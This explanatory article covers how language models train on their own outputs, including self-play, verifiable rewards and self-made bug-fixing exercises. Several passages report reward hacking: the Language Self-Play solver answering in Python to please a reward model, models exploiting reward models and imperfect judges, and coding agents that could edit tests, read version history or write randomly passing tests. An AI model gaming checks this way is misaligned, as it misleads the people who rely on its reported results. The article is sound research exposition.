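# Self-generated training data for language models and the difficulty of defining evaluation signals

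## The loop of generating, evaluating and retraining

Self-generated training data is text that a language model writes and developers then use to train it further. The usual procedure is a generate-evaluate-retrain loop ("the loop"). The model produces several outputs for a task, an evaluation signal (a test result, a human rating or a model's score) determines which of them count as good, and further training makes similar outputs more likely. Interest in the loop comes largely from a shortage of human-written data. Models already train on a large part of the public internet, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes such data as a limiting factor while computing power keeps growing. The loop is easiest to run where a fixed rule can determine whether an output is correct, as with a sum or a computer program. Essays, plans and advice have no such rule, and most of the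 disagreement about how far the loop can go concerns them.

### From human text to the model's own text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In his recorded lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses the public FineWeb dataset as a typical example. It contains about 44 terabytes of filtered web pages, or 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model continues documents, so when given the question "What is 2+2?", it may produce more text of the same sort and never answer 4.

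Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that answers requests. Developers keep the training algorithm but replace the data with example conversations, written or edited by people, that show a good reply to each request. This takes hours rather than the months needed for pretraining, but good examples are expensive. Karpathy also points out that a model does only a fixed amount of computation per token, so a worked solution that looks clear to a person may require too much computation at one step and waste tokens on trivial steps elsewhere. The writer cannot tell where this happens. Developers can avoid guessing by letting the model try many solutions and keeping those that reach the right answer.

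The training algorithm works the same way whoever wrote the text, so developers can train a model on its own answers just as they would on a person's. Without selection, however, this doesn't improve the model on average. If p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to task x, training on an answer pushes the parameters in the direction that raises log p(y|x). When developers draw answers at the model's own probabilities and train on all of them, the average push is the sum over y of p(y|x) times the gradient of log p(y|x), which equals the gradient of the sum of p(y|x). That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Only sampling noise remains, which over many rounds can contribute to model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy.

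Now suppose r(x,y) is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the model is trained only on the good ones. The target becomes p(y|x)r(x,y), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model could already generate all of these answers, so the new information is r, which is why the quality of the evaluation signal matters so much.

### One problem through five steps

The loop has five steps: obtain a task, sample answers, score them, train on the result, and repeat. In an example task from Karpathy's lecture, Emily buys three apples and two oranges for $13 in total, each orange costs $2, and the model has to find the price of an apple. The collection the problem comes from also records the answer, $3.

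Because a model picks each token by a weighted draw, the same question produces different answers. Suppose developers sample five:

- The first takes $4 for the oranges from $13 and divides the remaining $9 by three, giving $3.
- The second writes the equation 3a + 4 = 13 and solves it, giving $3.
- The third forgets that there are two oranges, subtracts only $2, and gets $3.67.
- The fourth divides $13 by all five pieces of fruit and gets $2.60.
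- The fifth reasons that there are three apples, so an apple costs $3.

In the third step, a small program compares each final number with 3. It passes the first, second and fifth answers. The fifth is nonsense that happens to end on the right number, so checking only the final number cannot catch it.

In the fourth step, developers fine-tune the model on the three outputs that passed, which makes those sequences of tokens more probable for similar questions. Alternatively, they can use reinforcement learning, which also uses the failures and makes each output more or less likely according to its reward. Developers can also change what the model sees between sampling and training. In the method that *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) examines, the model answers practice questions with the relevant rules in front of it, then trains on its correct answers with the rules removed, so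 that it has to learn to answer without them.

Then the cycle starts again with the retrained model. If training has helped, the model may now solve problems that it failed in all five earlier attempts, and these enter the training set for the first time. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a few rounds of this loop on Google's PaLM 2 models, marking each answer only as correct or incorrect. On competition mathematics and coding tests, their method, ReST-EM, significantly outperformed fine-tuning on human-written data alone, and it scaled well with model size. In each round, developers can either train the latest model further or go back to the original model and train it on everything collected so far. ReST-EM does the latter, according to *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026).

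The model can also write the tasks. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022) describes an early version of the whole loop. The model wrote new programming puzzles after seeing examples, proposed solutions, and trained on the solutions that the Python interpreter had confirmed. The only human-written solutions in the process were five examples in the prompt.

### Self-generated data and distillation

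Distillation also trains a model on model-written text, but the text comes from a different, stronger model. Karpathy suspects that OpenAI shows users only summaries of its reasoning models' working because competitors could train on the full text. The loop has no stronger model to copy, so any gain has to come from the model's own occasional successes and the signal that picks them out. A small model that improves by training on a large model's solutions is therefore not evidence that a model can improve itself.

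The term "synthetic data" covers both cases, and "self-improvement" can too. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated process that runs repeatedly without continuous human supervision, and it expressly allows teacher models and outside verifiers. On-policy self-distillation, described in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, is a mixed case. The teacher sees a verified solution while the student sees only the question. Teacher and student can be the same model, so no stronger model is involved, but the verified solution still comes from outside.

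### Why board games suited self-play

Game-playing programs ran a version of the loop before language models did. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first trained on the moves of human experts and defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and had it play itself 4.9 million times over about three days. It then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

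A single neural network takes a board position and outputs two things: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move the program looks ahead with a tree search, trying 1,600 continuations under the network's guidance, and the search yields an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then reduces the quantity

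(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search stronger. In a later, longer run, search raised the program's Elo rating from 3,055 for the network alone to 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75 percent of games.

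All of this rests on what Silver and colleagues list as "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The rules determine which moves are legal, what position follows from each, when the game is over and who has won. They therefore provide an evaluation signal for every finished game with almost no computation, and a practically endless supply of positions to learn from. Self-play also keeps the opponent at a suitable level, since it improves at the same rate as the player. The team still had to choose its scoring rules carefully, because the conventions human players use are not well defined when a game stops before the borders of territory are settled. They trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal alternative that gives a result for any final board.

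Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general program, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. After playing 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, it played 100 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. The method carried over from Go because all three games have two players with opposed interests, no hidden information, and rules that determine the winner. Karpathy (2023), in *Intro to Large Language Models*, contrasted such games with language, which generally lacks such an automatic and easily computed signal.

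### The debate in "Will scaling work?"

Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (Dwarkesh Podcast, December 2023) presents this contrast as a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than exists, so he thinks progress depends on getting models to produce their own. He sees two obstacles to this, evaluation and compute.

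The sceptic grants that AlphaGo could judge itself by whether it had won, but "novel reasoning doesn't have a concrete win condition". He adds that language models had so far been unable to correct their own reasoning, and research at the time mostly supported this second claim. Nine months later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still called self-correction largely ineffective, and reported that fine-tuning on a model's recorded corrections often failed to teach it. The paper proposed fixing this with reinforcement learning on the model's own live attempts at correction.

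The believer replies that a judge can be far from perfect. Models only have to be better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, and he thinks they plainly are. He says GPT-4 is better at explaining why an answer is wrong than at finding the right one. Once a model succeeds even one time in a hundred, training can reward that success, and the rate climbs to ten in a hundred and then to ninety. The developers then move on to harder tasks.

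Retraining on filtered outputs can improve a model even when most of those outputs are wrong. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, and a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 90 correct answers and 990 wrong ones, so 8.3 percent of the training set is correct, about eight times the model's original success rate. If the retrained model reproduces that mixture and the judge's mistakes are random, the next round of filtering produces a set that is 45 percent correct, and the round after that 88 percent.

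The judge's mistakes may not be random. Suppose it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, such as a fluent proof with a gap in the middle, and always rejects the other kinds. After one round, the model gives only answers that the judge accepts, so there is nothing left to filter out. The model's accuracy stays at 8.3 percent in every later round, even though the share of answers the judge accepts has risen from 11 percent to 100. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karpathy made the same point about Go, as The Decoder reported. If AlphaGo had trained against a model of which board positions human judges liked, it would have learned to produce positions that looked good but did not always win. The believer's condition, judging better than generating, is therefore enough to improve the first batch of data, but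 continued gains require a judge whose errors the model cannot learn to exploit.

The sceptic also doubts that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out abilities a model already has. He says nobody had shown that it could add new ones, and a better judge would not remove this doubt. The believer's example of a model improving from one success in a hundred to ninety doesn't answer it, since the model could already solve the task occasionally. The believer's argument depends on the next step, in which practice on 500-line programs makes 1,000-line programs possible.

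The sceptic's simpler objection is about compute. Methods modelled on AlphaGo run a language model at every node of a search tree, and the space of possible reasoning is vastly larger than the space of Go moves. He already thinks that scaling up models will take a billion times the compute used for the largest models of 2023, and search would add to that. AlphaZero supports him on where the compute goes: DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train the networks. But the compute needed for a given result can fall quickly. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, had cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40, and that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a whole team and millions of dollars. Those savings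 were easier to find because Go stayed the same, whereas the tasks given to language models grow longer and more varied as the models improve.

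## How a model produces its own tasks and answers

In the apple-and-orange example, a person wrote the problem and recorded the answer, and the model produced only the solutions. ReST-EM works the same way, and it is limited by its fixed list of problems. Once the model solves a problem on every attempt, the evaluation signal has no wrong solutions left to filter out, and the loop needs new problems. Yang and colleagues order the ways a model can acquire data by how much the model does itself, from selecting existing text, to learning from tools and simulators, to generating everything from its own parameters. Methods for producing tasks follow a similar order. Some imitate human examples, some draw questions from documents, and some have the model invent tasks from scratch.

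### Tasks modelled on human examples

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, their program showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model not trained to follow instructions, six of the human-written instructions and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and asked it for more. GPT-3 then wrote an example input and output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, where only a few answers are possible, it chose the answer first and then wrote an input to fit. When it wrote the input first, the examples tended to have the same answer. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.

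The program kept a new instruction only if its overlap with every earlier one was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. It also dropped examples that gave different outputs for the same input. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

None of these filters checks whether an answer is right. One of the researchers examined 200 random examples and found that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the outputs were acceptable, and 54 percent of the examples were sound in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the whole set raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The faulty data could help because the original GPT-3 produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should, and even a wrong answer in the right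 form teaches a model to answer and then stop. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model can teach itself to reason better.

Later projects reused the recipe but had a stronger model supply the answers. Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023, was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2023), which makes it a case of distillation.

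### Tasks drawn from documents

A model that imitates a few examples can only write about what it already knows, but documents bring in outside material. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used existing web pages as answers and had a model write the instruction that each page would answer. The model then selected the best pairs for training. On the Alpaca leaderboard, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained with two rounds of this method outperformed every other LLaMA-based model that did not rely on distillation.

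In the more recent *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a question and its answer from a passage, then answers the question without seeing the passage. The passages come from 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. As proposer, the model reads up to 5,992 tokens and writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a question whose answer is a number, an expression or a short string. As solver, the same model attempts the question eight times. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. Hiding the passage matters because a proposer that knows only what the solver knows struggles to write challenging questions, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive.

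The questions grew harder during training. At step 50, the proposer used a passage about the scale of the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, it used the same passage to generate a question about an alien planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses. Given the moon's size and distance, the solver has to find the distance to the star. This requires recalling the Sun's diameter and reasoning from proportions, although the correct option is again a figure stated in the passage.

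SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, from 35.8 to 44.9 percent on a set of mathematics and general reasoning tests. A larger Qwen3 model rose from 43.0 to 48.7, and two OctoThinker models rose from 14.7 to 25.2 and from 20.5 to 32.4. Much of the gain remained without documents. In a separate comparison, the 4B model reached 43.9 percent when trained with the corpus and 40.7 without it.

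### One model as proposer and solver

In the most extreme case, the model gets neither examples nor documents. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied this approach at Meta to open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions.

1. A special prompt asks the model to write a task that will stress-test another model. The model writes N such tasks.
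2. The same model, without that prompt, answers each task G times.
3. A reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an answer, gives each answer a score R. The average score on a task, V(q), shows how well the solver handles it.
4. The solver's training signal for an answer is R − V(q), so answers that beat the average for their task become more likely. The proposer's signal for a task is V − V(q), where V is the average over all N tasks.
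5. Both signals update the one set of parameters.

If the solver averages 6, 4 and 2 on three tasks, the overall average is 4 and the proposer's signals are −2, 0 and +2. Training then makes tasks like the third more likely. It also penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the proposer could lower the solver's scores by writing meaningless strings.

In this form the game, which Kuba and colleagues call LSP-Zero, is zero-sum because whatever raises the solver's reward lowers the proposer's. In some of their experiments, play degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

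To address this, Kuba and colleagues added a second reward, for quality. A copy of the model from before this training grades each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria. Two concern the task: whether a reader can tell what the user wants, and whether the instruction is clear and specific. The other five concern the answer, including whether it covers the core of the question and whether the user would understand it. The solver receives these points on top of its ordinary reward, and the proposer receives their average over the answers to its task. The proposer now gains from tasks that are both difficult and well formed, and the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report that with this addition, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

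The researchers compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Because ties count separately, the original model would win a third of the time against itself. Language Self-Play won 40.6 percent of comparisons, LSP-Zero 40.1 percent, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the existing Alpaca tasks 40.9 percent. These differences are too small to rank the three methods. The quality reward mattered more when training continued from the model already trained on the Alpaca tasks. Language Self-Play raised that model's win rate from 40.9 to 43.1 percent, while LSP-Zero lowered it to 40.0 percent.

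In the same continued run, Language Self-Play raised the win rate on Vicuna, a subset of conversational questions, from 28.7 to 46.3 percent, but it did worse on Koala, a subset of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues attribute the loss to the orderly style of the tasks that their prompts produce. The benchmark runs used a better reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and removing the quality reward in those runs lowered scores without causing a collapse. The Python episode may therefore have been caused as much by a weak reward model as by the missing quality score. The abstract of the later conference version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* adds mathematics and coding benchmarks.

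### Invented programs and the code executor

When the invented tasks are programs, a computer can produce the correct answers by running them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write short Python programs and inputs for them, and the system ran each program to obtain the output. Hiding the program, input or output creates a task. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs.

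The system accepts a proposed program only if it passes several tests. The program must run without error, return something, and use no package on a list of those that could damage the machine. It must also give the same output on two separate runs, because a program that depends on chance has no single right answer. Two runs can still miss such a program. For example, one that gives a different result one time in a hundred would pass about 98 percent of the time.

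Checking answers also takes care, because a task can have several correct ones. In one invented task, a program searched a list of numbers for a stretch adding up to a target, and the solver had to find an input that made the program return 1. The solver's list differed from the proposer's, but the system counted it as correct because the program returned 1 when run on it. Tasks that ask for a program include a short written description, since infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples. The system then tests the solver's program on input-output pairs that the solver has not seen.

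Training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an Alibaba model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of code and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the tasks involved only programs. Models that other groups trained on human-curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

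The gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, the method added 3.2 points, while training on curated mathematics problems added 4.5. "Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the practice tasks, since all these models had already been trained on enormous amounts of human text and code. The version specialised in code ended 3.6 points above the general one of the same size.

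### Why a task should be neither too easy nor too hard

A proposer needs a reward that reflects how useful a task is for training, and difficulty is the usual stand-in. Suppose the solver succeeds at a task with probability p and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its average reward is p. Like Language Self-Play, most of these methods train on the difference from the average, so a correct attempt gets a signal of 1 − p and a wrong one gets −p. The mean squared size of this signal is

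p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is the variance of the pass/fail reward. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. It is equally small at p = 0.99.

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task that it solves 1 percent of the time, all eight fail in 92 percent of batches. Every attempt then earns the average reward, so the computation produces no training signal. If the solver succeeds half the time, all eight attempts have the same outcome in less than 1 percent of batches.

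SPICE turns this into a reward for the proposer. It measures the variance over the solver's eight attempts and pays exp(−(variance − 0.25)²/0.02), which reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly half the attempts succeed. Absolute Zero pays the solver's failure rate, 1 − p, except that a task the solver always or never solves earns nothing. For eight attempts, the formulas give these rewards:

| Correct out of 8 | Variance | Absolute Zero's reward | SPICE's reward |
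|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's reward favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve at least once, while SPICE's variance reward favours tasks that it solves about half the time. Liu and colleagues compared these and two other rewards by changing only the proposer's reward in SPICE, their own system, again on Qwen3-4B-Base. Absolute Zero's reward gave 40.7 percent, a flat reward for any task solved sometimes but not always gave 41.4, and the reward from *R-Zero*, which also targets tasks near the edge of the solver's ability, gave 43.6. The variance reward gave 44.9. The 4.2-point gap between the best and worst rewards is nearly half of SPICE's total gain on this model.

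They also checked that each role was learning. Later proposers lowered the pass rate of a solver frozen at step 200 from 55 to 35 percent, and later solvers raised the pass rate against a proposer frozen at the same step from 55 to 85 percent. When a much larger fixed model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote the questions, all four models gained less than they did with SPICE, so a stronger question writer did not make up for the lack of adjustment to the solver.

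Absolute Zero's tests suggest a smaller role for the proposer. Training only the solver, with the model still writing the tasks, lowered performance by 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere when learned together. Dropping the tasks that ask for a program lowered performance by 3.0 points.

Proposer-solver systems resemble AlphaZero less than the name "self-play" suggests. In conference slides for *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that these systems are not zero-sum games and have no equilibrium to converge on. They compare the systems to a curriculum that the model writes for itself. They explain the 50 percent target by saying that the model has nothing new to learn from a task that is too easy, while a task that is too hard is noise to it.

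### Repeated, ill-posed and unsolvable tasks

A proposer tends to repeat the same few tasks. Self-Instruct filters out overlapping tasks after they are written. Absolute Zero tries to prevent repetition by showing the proposer several of its earlier tasks and asking for a different one. When a single fixed prompt was used instead, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger loss than from leaving the proposer untrained. SPICE gets its variety from the passages on which it bases its tasks.

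Ill-posed tasks are easy to catch only when a program runs them. SPICE penalizes the proposer 0.1 for a badly formed question but accepts any question in the right format, without checking that the answer the proposer took from the passage is correct. When that answer is wrong, the solver loses reward for answering correctly. The difficulty reward discourages some of these questions, because the proposer gets almost no reward if the solver never matches the wrong answer. But if the solver makes the same mistake as the proposer about half the time, the proposer gets the full reward.

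Guessing causes a related problem. When the solver cannot answer a four-option question at all, a random guess is still right a quarter of the time. Averaged over the possible results of eight guesses, SPICE's formula gives the proposer about 0.68 of the maximum reward for such a question, and it would give even more for an unanswerable question with two options. Variance in outcomes does not show that practice would change them. Free-form answers are harder to guess, and training on free-form questions alone gave 43.7 percent, against 42.0 for multiple choice alone and 44.9 for the mixture. But the order reversed on the general reasoning tests, so guessing is at most part of the explanation.

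The usual way to filter out unsolvable tasks is to give the proposer no reward when every attempt fails, but this also discards tasks that the solver would have managed on the ninth attempt. Kuba and colleagues use no such cut-off. Their proposer gets the most reward where the solver scores worst, and the example tasks they publish change accordingly during training. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, and after 1,500, one for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses described the last two as close to impossible but still attempted them. Both requests are clear and specific, so they satisfy the two quality criteria that concern the task,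 and no criterion covers feasibility. *CPMöbius* replaces the contest with a coach and a player that cooperate, which removes the direct reward for making the solver fail.

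## Evaluation when answers can be checked exactly

Language Self-Play relied on a reward model, which could not test whether a submarine design would work. For some tasks, developers can instead use an exact checker, a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output is correct. It may compare the output with a known answer, run tests on it, or verify a formal proof.

### Known answers, tests and formal proofs

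Matching a known answer takes the least computation. The checker compares the model's final number, expression or chosen option with the recorded answer. This works only for problems that someone has already solved, and, as in the apple example, the checker ignores everything before the final answer.

A test suite runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It accepts any program that behaves correctly on those inputs, even one that would fail on other inputs.

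A proof checker works on mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. It checks the reasoning itself, so it rejects a proof with a gap in the middle. It does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and most mathematics must first be translated into the formal language. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists what an earlier project on formal proofs needed: problems translated into Lean, direct checking of proofs, many attempts per problem, a second model to estimate which attempts were promising, and a starting model already trained on a large body of mathematics. The paper notes that many fields do not meet all of these conditions.

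### Fine-tuning on solutions that reach the right answer

STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") was an early form of the loop for questions that come with answers but no worked solutions. It started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

1. GPT-J sees a few worked examples and then a question, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the recorded one.
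3. For each question that GPT-J got wrong, the program asks again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. It keeps the new reasoning if it ends on that answer.
4. The program removes the hint, so that the example looks as if GPT-J had solved the question unaided.
5. Developers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept and return to step 1 with the improved model, until accuracy stops rising.

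Hints allow the training set to include questions that the model always fails without them. Their effect was clearest on addition. Without hints, GPT-J generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had learned the next shorter length, but with hints it learned several lengths at once.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with worked examples in its prompt and 72.5 percent after STaR. Without the hint step, STaR brought it to 68.8 percent. GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers with no reasoning scored 60.0 percent, and GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 percent when fine-tuned the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1 to 10.7 percent, and the hint step accounted for 0.6 points of that gain.

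Some of the CommonsenseQA solutions that the filter kept must have been lucky guesses. If GPT-J either knew an answer or picked one of the five options at random, a score of 36.6 percent would mean that it knew about 21 percent of the answers and that about 43 percent of the solutions kept in the first round were guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found poor reasoning behind correct answers. For example, GPT-J often restated the question as a requirement and then asserted that the chosen option met it. Drawing more varied answers made this worse, and the working that GPT-J learned to write gradually became meaningless.

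To solve harder problems, ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues tested on PaLM 2, has the model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and each programming problem 64 times. A program keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems do not fill the training set. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues also tried hints that revealed the answer, but these produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. A model that has seen the answer can give it whether or not its reasoning is sound, so checking the final answer no longer filters out bad solutions.

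Singh and colleagues used sampling about as varied as the setting that had harmed GPT-J, but it helped PaLM 2. PaLM 2 was a much stronger model, and its answers were numbers, expressions and programs, which are harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer with five options. On MATH, which contains competition problems, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, which contains programming problems, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. A second round on APPS lowered the test score while the score on the practice problems kept rising, which Singh and colleagues attributed to overfitting on only 2,342 problems.

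They also checked whether the gain came only from having more solutions to train on. For about 5,000 MATH questions, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on a single human-written solution per question and another on a single solution that the model had written. The second copy did better. They attribute this to model-written solutions being closer to what the model would produce anyway, which agrees with Karpathy's point that it is hard to write steps of the right size for a model.

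### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also learns from failed attempts, which STaR and ReST-EM discard. An exact checker scores every attempt 1 or 0, and training raises the average score, updating the model after each small batch of attempts.

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned on example conversations. Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward r for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, plus a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. The method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, then measured each attempt against the average, as Language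 Self-Play does, and divided the result by the spread of the rewards:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent accuracy on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are numbers. Taking a majority vote over many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The model's responses grew much longer, since the rules rewarded correctness and did not penalize length. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain came from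 using more computation on each problem.

Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs. The starting model's pretraining data already contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages that included answers generated by OpenAI models. Guo and colleagues describe the training as unlocking potential that the pretrained model already had, though whether that counts as a new ability is disputed.

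### Software agents that plant and repair bugs

Large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering was harder for DeepSeek because the tests took so long to run. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to software engineering with exercises that the model makes itself. The model is given real software projects with everything needed to run them, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. The same model makes and solves the exercises. It is a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model, taken from before that model's own reinforcement learning.

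As the proposer, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and damages the code by deleting parts of it or undoing past improvements. It then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. A separate program confirms that the original code passes, that the damaged code fails, and that each damaged file contributes to a failure. As the solver, the model then receives the damaged code and the missing tests, and has to change the code until every test passes.

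Wei and colleagues blocked two ways for the solver to cheat. The program restores the original test files before scoring, because the solver could edit them. It also erases the project's version history, where the solver could look up the undamaged code.

The solver earns +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer earns −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts succeed, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share that succeed. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest for bugs that the solver fixes about a quarter of the time. Unlike in SPICE, rewarding the proposer for difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suggest that a success rate measured on a few attempts is too noisy to learn from.

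The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When simply told to introduce a bug, the model tended to change a single line, for example by replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least from these bugs. Deleting substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of past changes worked best.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked bug reports from open-source projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is well above the usual measurement noise of about 2 points. Throughout training, the model also scored higher than a copy trained on human-written bug reports and tests from the same projects. It improved on these benchmarks, which consist of written bug reports, even though its self-made exercises contained none.

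Wei and colleagues also warn that, in theory, a proposer that controls the tests could write one that passes at random, whether or not the solver's repair works, at the rate that earns the proposer the most reward. Requiring the test to give the same result every time would not prevent this, because the test could compute a random-looking result from the text of the solver's code. The rules would still be exact, but passing would not show whether the repair worked. They advise keeping the exercises tied to varied real projects and preventing the proposer from drifting far from its original instructions.

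### A checker that is wrong 5 percent of the time

Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and also 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability a, the share of accepted answers that are right is

a / (a + 0.05(1 − a))

The same checker gives very different training sets depending on how hard the task is. For 10,000 attempts:

| Model is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
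|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The filter is weakest on the hardest tasks, where the model has the most to learn. When the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, the checker must reject all but about one in 500 wrong answers to keep 83 percent of accepted answers right. Checkers accept lucky guesses far more often than that on multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek-R1's training questions included 22,000 of these in science, with four to eight options each.

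A checker that rejects right answers does less damage if it rejects them at random. If the checker in the table also rejected a random half of all right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 83 percent to 71 percent, and developers would have to sample about twice as many attempts to collect the same number of right ones. If a checker always rejects the same kind of right answer, training also teaches the model to avoid a valid method.

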